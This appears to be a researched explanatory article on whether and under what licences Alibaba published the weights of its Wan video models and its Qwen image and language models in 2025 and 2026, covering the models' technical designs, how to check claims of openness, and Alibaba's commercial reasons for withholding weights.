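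Huang and colleagues trained it on about 200 hours of video in five dance styles. In their comparison, it averaged 8.46 for dance quality, against 6.23 and 6.06 for two earlier systems. Users can teach it a particular routine by training a LoRA on 16 example videos. The paper links to copies on Hugging Face and ModelScope. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a user's article on Hugging Face, dates the release there to 13 July and gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

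*Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the movements and expressions in one video and gives them to a character in a still picture. Older systems usually reduce the performer to a moving skeleton first. Wan-Animate-2 works directly from the performer's video instead, because errors in the skeleton spoil the result and a skeleton taken from one body may not fit another. Each moment of the new clip draws only on the same moment of the original, which keeps the computing manageable. An optional LoRA lets users change the camera position with a phrase such as "top angle".

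Wang and colleagues promise to publish the weights of the main version, Wan-Animate-2-Base, but make no such promise for Wan-Animate-2-Lite, a faster version that can animate a character live, for instance for a streaming host. They justify the release by saying that closed platforms increasingly offer character animation and that open systems have not matched their quality. This argument is odd coming from Alibaba, which had by then kept four main versions of Wan closed.

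The only source for the actual release is *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026), a page from Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. It dates the weights to 7 August, one day after the Wan 3.0 beta opened, and gives the licence as Apache 2.0. It also lists a "distilled" version, which normally means one trained to need fewer steps. It is unclear whether this is the Lite model from the paper. Atlas Cloud's dates may be off by a few days, since it dates Wan-Dancer to 17 July, four days later than *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* does.

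Both models seem to use technology that Alibaba had already made public. Huang and colleagues built Wan-Dancer on the image-to-video model from the original Wan report. The other model's full name, Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B, suggests that it is based on Wan 2.2, and Wang and colleagues left most of the underlying network unchanged. Alibaba could therefore publish both without releasing the weights of Wan 2.5 or later versions. Users get new tools for particular tasks, but neither replaces a general video model.

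### Claims that Wan 2.7 is open

Many web pages say that one of the closed versions is open source or is expected to become so. MindStudio's *What Is Wan 2.5 Video?* calls Wan 2.5 "open-source" in its subtitle. *Wan 3.0 AI Video Generator* (zhao68733, 2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools, described Wan 3.0 as a new open-source model launched on 1 May. The entry is dated 27 May 2026, more than two months before the Wan 3.0 beta. According to Atlas Cloud, other pages also list a licence, model sizes and 4K video for Wan 3.0, but Alibaba's price list for it goes no higher than 1080p.

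The mistake about Wan 2.7 probably began as a forecast. Nemo Video, another seller of video tools, predicted that the weights would follow four to eight weeks after the launch and would likely come under Apache 2.0, like those of Wan 2.2. That was a reasonable guess given what Alibaba had done with Wan 2.1, but the eight weeks ran out around the end of May and the forecast stayed online. A reader in July could easily have mistaken it for news, and another website could have copied the licence without the "likely". According to Atlas Cloud, some people also claim that Alibaba gave in to pressure and released part of Wan 2.7.

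The official pages contradict all of this. On 20 August 2026, Atlas Cloud counted 27 models under the Wan-AI account on Hugging Face and six code repositories under Wan-Video on GitHub. The highest version number in either place was 2.2. Atlas Cloud rents out Wan 2.7, so it benefits if people believe they can't download it. It also makes at least one technical error, describing Wan 2.2's 720p video as enlarged 480p when Wan-AI lists 720p as a supported resolution. But the count is easy to repeat, and it agrees with Alibaba's announcements and with The Next Web's report a few days later.

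Anyone can check a new claim in a few minutes:

1. Look for the version number under Wan-AI on Hugging Face and ModelScope, and ignore files from other accounts.
2. Open the list of files and check that it includes many gigabytes of weights.
3. Read the licence in that same folder. The one for Wan 2.2 does not carry over to 2.7.
4. Look under Wan-Video on GitHub for the matching code and a link to the weights.

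Atlas Cloud suggests a stricter rule, that official weights appear on the day Alibaba announces a model. Wan 2.1 is a counterexample, so a model without weights at launch is worth checking again some months later.

The download pages don't show every Wan release. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, which studied the public models closely, concluded that Wan 2.2 was the last release with a "2.x" name. By then Alibaba had launched 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, but had not put any of them on Hugging Face. The article also predicted that Wan 3.0 would be fully open, a week before Alibaba started the closed beta.

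No reports of weights for Wan 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 or 3.0 seem to have appeared between August and early December 2026. Many people had asked for a release, so one would probably have attracted attention. But the last dated count of the official pages is from 20 August, so the only evidence that no weights came out after that is the lack of news.

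## Which Qwen and Wan image models can be downloaded

Alibaba has been less consistent about releasing the weights of its image models than those of its video models. In 2025 it published the weights of its main Qwen image models under Apache 2.0. In 2026 it withheld the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0, then released Qwen-Image-2.1 for download in September under a licence that requires separate permission for commercial use. The newer Wan image models are available only as hosted services.

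| Release | Date | Parameters | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19 August 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | September 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | December 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31 December 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
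| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 10 February 2026 | 7 billion | No | None |
| Wan2.7-Image | 1 April 2026 | Not announced | No | None |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | Not announced | No | None |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 20 September 2026 | 7 billion | Yes | Research licence |
| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | 9 October 2026 | 7 billion | Yes | Research licence |

### The 2025 releases

Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image with its weights and technical report, according to Qwen. The team mainly claimed that the model could draw long, complicated text in pictures, especially in Chinese. VentureBeat's reviewer found its text not noticeably better than that of Midjourney, a closed American service.

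Qwen-Image-Edit followed two weeks later. According to Qubrid AI, a company that sells access to models, it was built on the same 20-billion-parameter network and processed the source picture in two ways. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images, identified what the picture showed, while a separate encoder recorded how it looked. Alibaba updated the editing model in September and December. Users who wanted to both make and edit pictures therefore had two large models to download.

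On 31 December, Alibaba updated its image model to Qwen-Image-2512. Qwen said the update greatly reduced the "AI-generated" look, especially in people, and produced finer natural detail. VentureBeat presented it as a free alternative to Google's closed Nano Banana Pro for companies that need predictable costs or want to run a model on their own systems.

invideo's *Qwen Image Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells video tools, lists all these models as open under Apache 2.0, on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. It adds Qwen-Image-Layered to the list and calls the split between open and closed models "clean", with everything up to December 2025 on the open side. That may be slightly too neat. LLM Reference's *Qwen Image Models by Alibaba*, a directory page, also lists an API-only model called Qwen-Image-Max, which Alibaba may have been selling at around the same time as the last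 open releases.

Another Alibaba team had an open image model, Z-Image. According to invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026), it entered the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on 8 December 2025 as the highest-ranked open-source image model. By then Alibaba had withheld the weights of Wan 2.5, so it was still releasing the weights of image models after it had stopped doing so for its main video models.

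### Whether Alibaba ever released Qwen-Image-2.0

When Qwen-Image-2.0 came out on 10 February 2026, The Decoder reported that it was available through an invitation-only test of Alibaba's API or a free demo on Qwen Chat. It also said that open weights were likely to follow. Many people on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running models at home, thought so too. They were particularly interested because the new model had 7 billion parameters, about a third as many as the old one, and could fit on ordinary gaming hardware.

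The Decoder wrote that the weights of the first Qwen-Image had arrived about a month after the model, but according to Qwen's own dates, both came out on 4 August. The delay that made people patient in February had therefore never happened, at least not with Qwen-Image. Launching a model without weights was already a departure from what the team had done before.

Three months later, on 11 May, the team published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*. It covers the design and training at length but doesn't mention a release of weights or give the model's size. One of its sample prompts asks for an image that includes the words "smaller model, faster speed" in Chinese.

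Someone who wrote a Chinese summary of the report searched the Qwen-Image code repository and found only announcements and examples of how to run the models. The training code and the new network were missing, and the latest change was made on 10 February. In August, invideo still listed 2.0 and the more expensive 2.0 Pro as available only through Alibaba's API and Qwen Chat, with no announced plan to open them. LLM Reference listed both as API-only on 17 October.

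The weights were almost certainly not public by mid-October. Qwen doesn't seem to have said outright that it would withhold them, so this conclusion is based on their absence from every place where they ought to be. That absence is still fairly strong evidence because the model family is so popular.

Some sites nevertheless treat the model as open. In *Qwen-Image-2.0 Launch*, alckasoc (2026) seems to rank it among open-weight image models and mistakes the technical report's date for the launch date. Such a mistake about openness can come from a page like LLM Reference's, which labels the whole Qwen-Image family "Apache 2.0" and "Open source" at the top, though the text underneath separates the downloadable models from the API-only ones. The Apache 2.0 label is wrong for 2.0 and 3.0, which have no public weights, and for 2.1, which has a different licence.

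### How one model both draws and edits

Qwen-Image-2.0 replaced the separate models for making and editing pictures with one. A language model called the prompt enhancer first rewrites the user's request as a detailed description of the layout, lighting and materials. For an edit, it is meant to write a concise instruction instead, because the source picture already supplies most of the detail. The team built the enhancer from Qwen3.5-9B, so it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that draws the picture.

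Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, then processes the prompt together with any source pictures and turns them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A separate encoder compresses the source pictures. Before the drawing begins, the program throws away Qwen3-VL's version of the pictures and puts the compressed ones in its place:

$$h = \operatorname{Concat}(\mathcal{E}_x, h_y)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_x$ is the compressed picture data and $h_y$ is Qwen3-VL's representation of the text. The diffusion model receives both as a single sequence, so it can get the meaning of an instruction such as "put the hat on the cat" from Qwen3-VL and the exact pattern of the cat's fur from the compressed picture. Without a source picture, the same network generates the image from the text alone.

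Version 2.0 also compresses images differently. The first Qwen-Image turned each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position in a smaller grid, with 16 numbers per position. Version 2.0 uses blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 64 numbers per position. The total count of numbers stays the same, but the grid has a quarter as many positions, which makes training faster and helps the model work at up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The Decoder also describes two changes inside the diffusion model, a simpler scaling step and a different kind of processing block. The team changed the block because training on text and pictures together had produced extremely large internal values.

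The team first trained the network for 700,000 steps at low resolution, with nine examples of making a picture for every example of editing one. Over another 250,000 steps, they moved up to full resolution and raised the share of editing examples to three in ten. After 10,000 steps on hand-picked pictures, they used reinforcement learning to train the network to earn higher scores from other models. These models scored new pictures on beauty, portraits and fidelity to the prompt, and edits on whether the network had made the requested change and left the rest of the picture alone.

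The finished model needs 40 passes to remove the noise from a picture. To reduce this, the team trained a faster "student" version to produce pictures that the slower "teacher" might have made, using a method called distribution matching distillation. The student's parameters $\theta$ change according to this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t,t,c) - s_{\text{real}}(x_t,t,c))\,\nabla_\theta x_\theta\big]$$

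The student makes a picture $x_\theta$ for a prompt $c$, and the program adds noise at level $t$ to get $x_t$. The term $s_{\text{real}}$ is the direction that would make the noisy picture more typical of the teacher, and $s_{\text{fake}}$ is the direction that would make it more typical of the student. Training uses the difference $s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}}$ to make the student's pictures more like the teacher's. When the student's pictures match the teacher's, the difference is zero and the student stops changing.

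The student model needs only four passes. The team judged its images comparable to those from the 40-pass versions, but supported this with sample images rather than a measurement.

### Comparisons with the older Qwen models

The team's main evidence of progress comes from LMArena, a public site where visitors choose the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them. The site turns these votes into Elo scores. On 22 April 2026, Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 1168 for making pictures from text, ranking ninth overall and first among Chinese models.

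The team reports "substantial improvements" over its earlier models and plots them in a chart, but its discussion doesn't give the older models' scores. An Elo score means little without another to compare it with. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. The blind votes are a good test, and a top-ten place is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, but we can't tell from its score of 1168 alone how far it had moved ahead of Qwen-Image-2512.

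A more exact comparison tests only the compression, by measuring how closely 256 by 256 pixel images match the originals after being compressed and restored. On ordinary photographs, the old and new versions both scored 33.42 decibels, where higher is better. On images full of text, the score fell from 36.63 to 32.81, or roughly 2.4 times as much squared error. The new compressor still scored higher than the others tested that shrink images by the same factor.

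This is a little surprising, because Qwen promotes the model for its text rendering. The improvement in lettering must come from something else, such as the stronger language model, the extra training or the prompt enhancer. The loss should also matter less in a large picture, where each letter covers more pixels.

The team also shows side-by-side examples. Qwen-Image-2512 miswrote many Chinese characters and mixed up the font sizes. When the team asked for a hat on a cat, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed the colour and pattern of the fur, while 2.0 kept the cat as it was. The team judged 2.0 best in every example it discusses. Because the team chose the examples, they illustrate what the model can do but are weaker evidence of how often it does it.

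Outsiders can repeat these tests through the API, but without the weights they can't confirm that the hosted model is the one in the report. The team describes a base version, one trained with reinforcement learning and one that generates an image in four passes. Customers receive only the image, so they can't confirm which version made it.

### Wan2.7-Image

On 27 April 2026, Alibaba's Wan team published *Wan-Image* (2026), a long technical report on Wan2.7-Image, the image model among that month's closed releases. The link on the report's first page leads to an image generator hosted on Wan's website.

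The report describes a system in which a language model called the Planner decides what to draw and a diffusion model called the Visualizer draws it. If a user asks for an illustrated version of "The Tortoise and the Hare", the Planner writes the story until it reaches a place for a picture. It then writes a detailed description for the Visualizer and continues the story using the new picture as input. The system accepts up to 9 pictures and can produce a set of 12 with the same characters and style.

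Another network, the refiner, enlarges the finished pictures to between 2K and 4K. In one mode it may redraw faulty parts, such as misspelt words. In the other it sharpens details without changing the structure, which is safer for a portrait that must stay recognisable.

Wan2.7-Image's Planner started out as a Qwen-VL model, so part of the model comes from the Qwen family. The Wan team made Wan2.7-Image, though, and Alibaba sells it under the Wan name.

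To compare Wan2.7-Image with its rivals, the team had people judge pictures in pairs and calculated a score:

$$\text{win score} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{both good}}{\text{total}}$$

A model gets half a point when both pictures are good and nothing when both are bad. By this measure, the team ranked Wan2.7-Image ahead of ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, but behind Google's Nano Banana Pro overall. The team also reported a pass rate of around 80% for interactive editing and for sets of pictures.

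The Wan report claims that its long text rivals professional typesetting. The Qwen team tested Wan2.7 Pro against its own model and found that it ignored the requested Chinese text and produced unrelated content in one test, and wrote the same poem twice in another. Both teams work for Alibaba and were promoting their own models, so neither is an independent source.

Alibaba published detailed papers on Qwen-Image-2.0 and Wan2.7-Image within about two weeks of each other but released the weights of neither, so a detailed paper is poor evidence that a model's weights are public or will be soon. Another laboratory could learn a good deal from either report, including how the teams filtered their pictures and in what order they trained each part. To get a working model, it would have to collect its own data and pay for the training, and the result would be a different model. Someone who wants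 to run Wan2.7-Image at home can't do so with the report alone.

### Qwen-Image-3.0 and the return of weights

Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026, again without releasing the weights. The launch was easy to miss. In August, invideo said it had seen the name "qwen-image-3.0-pro" in Alibaba's catalogue in late July, but believed the company had not announced the model. By mid-October, LLM Reference listed Qwen-Image-3.0 as API-only.

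On 20 September, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 with its weights, a release gen-ai.news described as quiet. The model makes and edits pictures, can combine up to ten reference images, and supports transparent backgrounds, which designers need when they place an object on top of something else. Users could again download a recent Qwen image model, but not one from the latest generation, the hosted 3.0.

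Qwen-Image-2.1 is probably a development of 2.0. Both have a 7-billion-parameter drawing model and the same kind of text encoder, and both make and edit images at 2K. Unsloth AI's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed version of the new model, contains only the part that removes noise, so users have to add Qwen3-VL and the picture compressor themselves. If 2.1 was developed from 2.0, people waiting for the 2.0 weights got something close to them after seven months, although 2.0 itself stayed closed.

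Before quantization, the drawing model takes up about 14 gigabytes, compared with 40 for the first Qwen-Image. In *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, Martindale (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware that the model could make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The claim that it beats Nano Banana is based on Alibaba's internal tests.

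Alibaba released a faster version, Turbo, less than three weeks later. According to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026), Turbo needs 8 passes where the base model needs 40. It has the same number of parameters as the base model, so it takes up as much memory but should run up to five times as fast. The team used step distillation, the general approach behind the four-pass version of 2.0. Alibaba also sells Turbo through an API, so customers can run it on the company's servers or their own.

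LLM Reference's list of 17 October shows no later Qwen image model with public weights, but Alibaba could have released one between then and December.

### What the research licence allows

Many of the people who had asked for weights also wanted to use them commercially, and for them the September release only partly restored the old policy. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, reported that observers had noticed the loss of the Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen lists Turbo's licence as "qwen-research", and Unsloth AI's copy of the base model has the same label.

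The wording of Alibaba's earlier research licences is a useful guide to this one, though the terms may differ. In an older licence on Hugging Face, for language models then called Tongyi Qianwen, "non-commercial" means for research or evaluation. Commercial users have to ask Alibaba for a licence. Another early Qwen licence, in jklj077's edit *Update LICENSE*, requires a separate licence for any use that the agreement doesn't expressly cover.

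A hobbyist can download Qwen-Image-2.1 and experiment with it at home. If the old definition still applies, however, a strict reader could say that making birthday cards for friends needs permission, because it is neither research nor evaluation. Alibaba seems unlikely to object to that. Selling prints or charging for a LoRA would be riskier. Under the earlier licence, users own their changes to a model, but this doesn't give them the right to sell something that depends on Alibaba's weights. Apache 2.0 allows all of these uses for Qwen-Image-2512.

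A company can probably test 2.1 internally to see whether it is good enough, but it needs an agreement with Qwen to put the model in a product or use it for advertising. It can still use the 2025 models without permission, as long as it keeps the required notices when it passes on the files. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Alibaba can't apply the new terms to copies already released under the old ones. The company can therefore choose an older, larger model with few conditions, a newer one that requires permission, or the API.

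Under the earlier Qwen licence, users also lose all their rights if they sue anyone on the grounds that the model or its pictures infringe their intellectual property, which would matter to publishers and film studios. Apache 2.0 is milder, because only a patent lawsuit can end a user's rights, and only the patent rights granted by the licence. Disputes under the Qwen licence go to the courts in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. A company that expects to rely on 2.1 should check whether Alibaba has kept these terms.

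Civitai could probably offer 2.1 as a free download. The earlier licence lets people distribute copies and modified versions under certain conditions, and Unsloth AI has posted its compressed copy of 2.1 under the research licence. But Civitai would need a separate licence to sell pictures made with 2.1 in its generator, though it doesn't need one for the first Qwen-Image.

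## Why Alibaba withheld the weights

Alibaba has kept its main video models closed since September 2025, but it doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it withheld the weights of any particular Qwen or Wan model. The most likely reason is money. In March 2026 its chief executive set a very large revenue target for cloud and AI, and expected paid access to models to provide much of the growth. But most of the evidence for this motive concerns language models, and Alibaba still publishes the weights of many of those.

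### Three closed models in three days

Ding explained the releases of early April in business terms. Alibaba launched the image upgrade, Wan2.7-Image, alongside Qwen3.5-Omni, which can process voice and pictures as well as text, and Qwen3.6-Plus, built mainly for coding and for agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ding argued that closed models give Alibaba more control and let it charge more users directly. The company needed the income partly because its e-commerce business was weak. It had also raised its cloud and storage prices by as much as 34% and launched Wukong, a paid agent service for companies.

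Other outlets gave much the same reason. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* linked the closed models to Alibaba's effort to make more profit from AI. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* added that the cloud division faced intense competition from ByteDance. These accounts aren't fully independent, since The Decoder cites Bloomberg for Alibaba's revenue target. In its announcement of Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba Cloud (2026) described the model's abilities and where to buy access, but gave no reason for withholding the weights.

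### Two ways to earn money from a model

An API earns money directly. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to CnTechPost, Qwen3.6-Plus cost as little as 2 yuan ($0.29) per million input tokens. At that price, a billion tokens, or thousands of books' worth of text, cost about $290, so Alibaba needs an enormous number of requests to make much money this way.

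Open weights earn money indirectly. A company that downloads a large model still needs powerful computers to run it, and if it rents them from Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba gets the rent. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made this argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai, as Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reported on 6 February. Tsai said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from the ones they give away. Alibaba also has a cloud, and was making money because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". (Inference means running a finished model.)

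The weakness in Tsai's argument is that customers can run an open model elsewhere. Suppose ten companies pay to use a closed model. If Alibaba publishes the weights, thirty might use it, but twenty-five might run it on their own machines or a competitor's cloud. Alibaba then gains only if the other five spend more on Alibaba's cloud than the original ten spent on the API.

Alibaba supported the argument with its cloud results. Cloud revenue had grown by 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and revenue from AI products had more than doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. The cloud business did well while many Qwen models were open, but Alibaba didn't separate the customers who came because of Qwen from those who rented computers for something else.

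Two months later, an unnamed person familiar with the company's strategy contradicted Tsai, saying in the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* that open source did nothing for the cloud business. The same article reported that Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out processors, which is the business Tsai was describing. The person may have meant that too few of those rentals came from Qwen users, but nobody has published figures that would settle it.

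Alibaba's management still voiced Tsai's side of the argument after the closures. In the call on June-quarter results, management said that Alibaba's own models and other developers' models had similar profit margins on its platform, and that a thriving open-source ecosystem was good for the platform in the long run. The source is StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a machine-translated record of the call. If the record is accurate, Alibaba doesn't earn a better margin by selling its own models, and the advantage of a closed model would be that customers can't get it without paying Alibaba or one of its resellers.

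When a Civitai customer makes a clip with Wan 2.2 on Civitai's own machines, Alibaba probably gets no money. But if the customer chooses Wan 2.7, Civitai pays fal, which presumably pays Alibaba.

### The $100 billion target

On 19 March 2026 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, set a goal of more than $100 billion in cloud and AI revenue within five years. Caixin Global (2026) calls this an annual target. The transcript in Moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call* supports that reading, because an analyst asked what yearly growth rate the goal implied and Wu replied that the analyst could work it out with a calculator. The Decoder's wording, "$100 billion in AI revenue over the next five years", leaves out the cloud and could be read as a five-year total.

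The target counts only sales to outside customers. Wu said these had passed 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, in the first eleven months of the financial year. To reach $100 billion a year in five years, they would need to grow by roughly 45% a year. Alibaba's cloud sales to outside customers were growing fast, but below that rate. They had grown by 35% in the December quarter, and Alibaba (2026) reported 40% for the following quarter.

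Wu expected the most growth from "model-as-a-service", meaning access to models through an API, and said it should become the cloud division's largest product. Alibaba would move "from selling resources to selling intelligence", charging for the work a model does and not just for the computers. This is the strongest public evidence of a commercial motive, because it comes from the person in charge and a closed model suits the plan. But Wu didn't say that the plan required closed weights, and also expected many larger companies to run models privately. Some of those customers would want a model they can install themselves.

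Developers used to train models mostly on fixed collections of text, but Wu said that much of the useful data for agents now comes from customers, so Alibaba needed more users to improve its models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines normally sends Alibaba no data. This could be another reason to prefer hosted models, though Wu didn't say so.

Alibaba was under pressure when Wu set the target. The Associated Press reported that quarterly profit had fallen by 67%, which management blamed mainly on investment, including heavy spending on rapid delivery of food and groceries. Free Qwen models were at most a small part of the problem.

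ByteDance was a more direct threat. It had organised its cloud sales around the number of tokens customers use, according to the Financial Times. On 16 March, Alibaba set up a group with a similar focus, the Alibaba Token Hub, which is run by Wu and combines model development with the API business and the company's AI apps. Alibaba Cloud says the group's task is "to create, deliver, and apply tokens".

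API sales were still small compared with the target. According to StatementDog's record, they were running at more than 16 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) a year in August 2026. At least one other revenue figure in the translation is badly wrong, so this one may not be exact. But it fits the Financial Times' description of a business that made up only a small share of cloud revenue in the spring and had low margins because of competition.

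### Lin Junyang's departure

Lin Junyang, the technical head of Qwen, resigned in early March. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) quotes his post: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen". Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of Qwen's training, left at about the same time. Hui Binyuan, who led its coding model, had gone to Meta in January. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that Wu accepted Lin's resignation in a memo on 5 March. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took temporary charge of Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen.

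The Financial Times connected these changes to open source. It described Lin as a leading supporter of free, downloadable models and reported that senior managers had pressed Lin over the cost of training them. The pressure increased after three other Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models that were better than Qwen at coding. The person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said Lin's team was "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source". By this account, Zhou would align model development with the cloud division's revenue goals.

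The staff memo confirms that Zhou took over, but all the criticism of open source comes from the Financial Times's unnamed sources, and Alibaba declined to comment. The source who gave the harshest quotation also praised Zhou warmly and may have wanted the new leadership to look good. The reasoning about rivals also has a gap, because Ding lists MiniMax among the companies that prefer to open their models. MiniMax's success in coding was therefore a reason to improve Qwen, but not necessarily to close it.

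Other insiders gave accounts of Lin's departure that don't depend on a dispute about weights. In Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, an unnamed source blamed Alibaba's habit of making several teams compete on the same problem. Caixin Global reported disagreements over how to organise the lab. Lin wanted to keep the early and late stages of training together and to give the Qwen team more control of its own computing systems. CnTechPost also described a plan to split the team into several units, which would have left Lin with much less to manage.

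It is unclear whether Lin was more committed to open source than Zhou Jingren. Caixin Global's sources said Zhou Jingren had set the open-source strategy. Former staff quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* gave Lin and Zhou Chang, a different executive who later joined ByteDance, much of the credit for Alibaba's early commitment to open source. Both accounts could be true if Zhou Jingren approved the policy and the other two pushed for it and carried it out.

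The dates are stronger evidence against the idea that Lin's departure led to the closures. Alibaba withheld the weights of Wan 2.5 in September 2025, more than five months before Lin left. Lin's team launched Qwen-Image-2.0 without weights in February 2026, while Lin was still in charge. The new leadership may still have made Alibaba more willing to withhold weights.

Alibaba was withholding weights before Qwen3-Max, the September 2025 model that Jordamøn calls its first major one without public weights. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reported that the whole Max series, Alibaba's largest language models, had been available only through an API. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, a DeepLearning.AI article, noted that when Qwen3-Max came out, Alibaba also published the weights of Qwen3-VL, a large model for text and images. Alibaba was already selling access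 to its top language model and giving others away, so the bigger change in September 2025 was in video, where it had previously published the weights of its main models.

The Financial Times article is almost entirely about language models. It discusses coding, agents and token sales, and doesn't mention Wan or Qwen-Image. Its only reference to video is to Happy Horse, a popular model that had appeared anonymously that week and that the unnamed source said Alibaba had developed. The Financial Times called Happy Horse open source, which would suggest that Alibaba hadn't withheld its weights, but this is weak evidence because the article names no licence or download page.

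### Promises of more open models

Alibaba promised several times to keep releasing open models, but the promises became narrower. In August 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, claimed that Qwen was open in every size and for every kind of data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). He was exaggerating, since the Max models were closed. In an email on 5 March 2026, quoted by Yicai Global, Wu said the company would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy". When Alibaba announced Qwen3.6-Plus four weeks later, its promise covered only selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes".

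CnTechPost's report on the March memo helps explain the narrower wording. It said, without giving a source, that Alibaba was trying to balance open models against commercial income and to assess how those models affected its API sales. A company with that concern could reasonably keep its best model for paying customers and give away models too small to replace it.

The most important promise for Wan came from ModelScope. AI-RADAR reported that ModelScope's account on X had confirmed that Alibaba would keep releasing open Qwen and Wan models. *Alibaba Commits to Continuous Open-Sourcing of Qwen and Wan Models*, on a site for people who run models at home, described the same pledge and was online by mid-April 2026, so ModelScope had made the statement by then. Neither page quotes the post or gives its exact date.

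These websites may have made the pledge sound stronger than it was. The second told readers that the pledge "guarantees a steady pipeline" of new models. AI-RADAR mistakenly called Wan a large language model, so it probably didn't examine the statement closely. "New Wan models" could mean the next flagship or a specialised tool, and neither page gives a version number or a deadline.

ModelScope made a similar statement at its developer conference in Nanjing, and this time the exact wording is available. gentic.news' *Alibaba's Qwen Team Announces More Open-Source Models Coming at ModelScope DevCon* quotes the account as writing "there will be more open Qwen models!" The post doesn't mention Wan, so anyone who cites it as a promise about video is probably mistaken.

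### What happened to the language models

Alibaba quickly kept its promise about Qwen3.6. Qwen's list of open releases on GitHub has one Qwen3.6 model on 16 April and another on 22 April. In the names below, the number before "B" or "T" is the model's size in billions or trillions of parameters, and a number after "A" is how many of them are active at each step.

| Date in 2026 | Language or multimodal model | Weights public? |
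|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes |
| 31 March | Qwen3.5-Omni | No |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | No |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Yes |
| Between April and August | Qwen3.7-Max | No |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, from 12 August |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | No |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes |

The open Qwen3.6 models were much smaller than the largest open Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters. Alibaba then launched Qwen3.7-Max without weights, and Qwen's list has no open releases between 22 April and 12 August. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article, noted that Alibaba had also started charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. It concluded that the company now cared more about earning revenue from its best models than about reaching as many people as possible,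 which looked right in early summer.

Alibaba then reversed course for one model, saying when it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August that it would publish the weights the following week. Lv explained this as a response to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that had won customers with cheap, open models. Alibaba hoped for more influence over the software that people build around agents, and it had a large cloud of its own while DeepSeek's service was struggling to meet demand. This resembled Tsai's argument from February.

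According to Qwen's list, the weights did appear on 12 August, on Hugging Face and ModelScope, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Qwen explains on the download page that this public version accepts only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba sells, can also process images, answer without the long reasoning, and use built-in tools. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the weights come under a custom licence, not a standard open one.

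Very few people could run Qwen3.8-Max themselves. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 4.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of sixty 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Alibaba could therefore publish them without losing many small customers, who would still have to pay somebody to run the model. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* pointed out that they would often be paying Alibaba Cloud.

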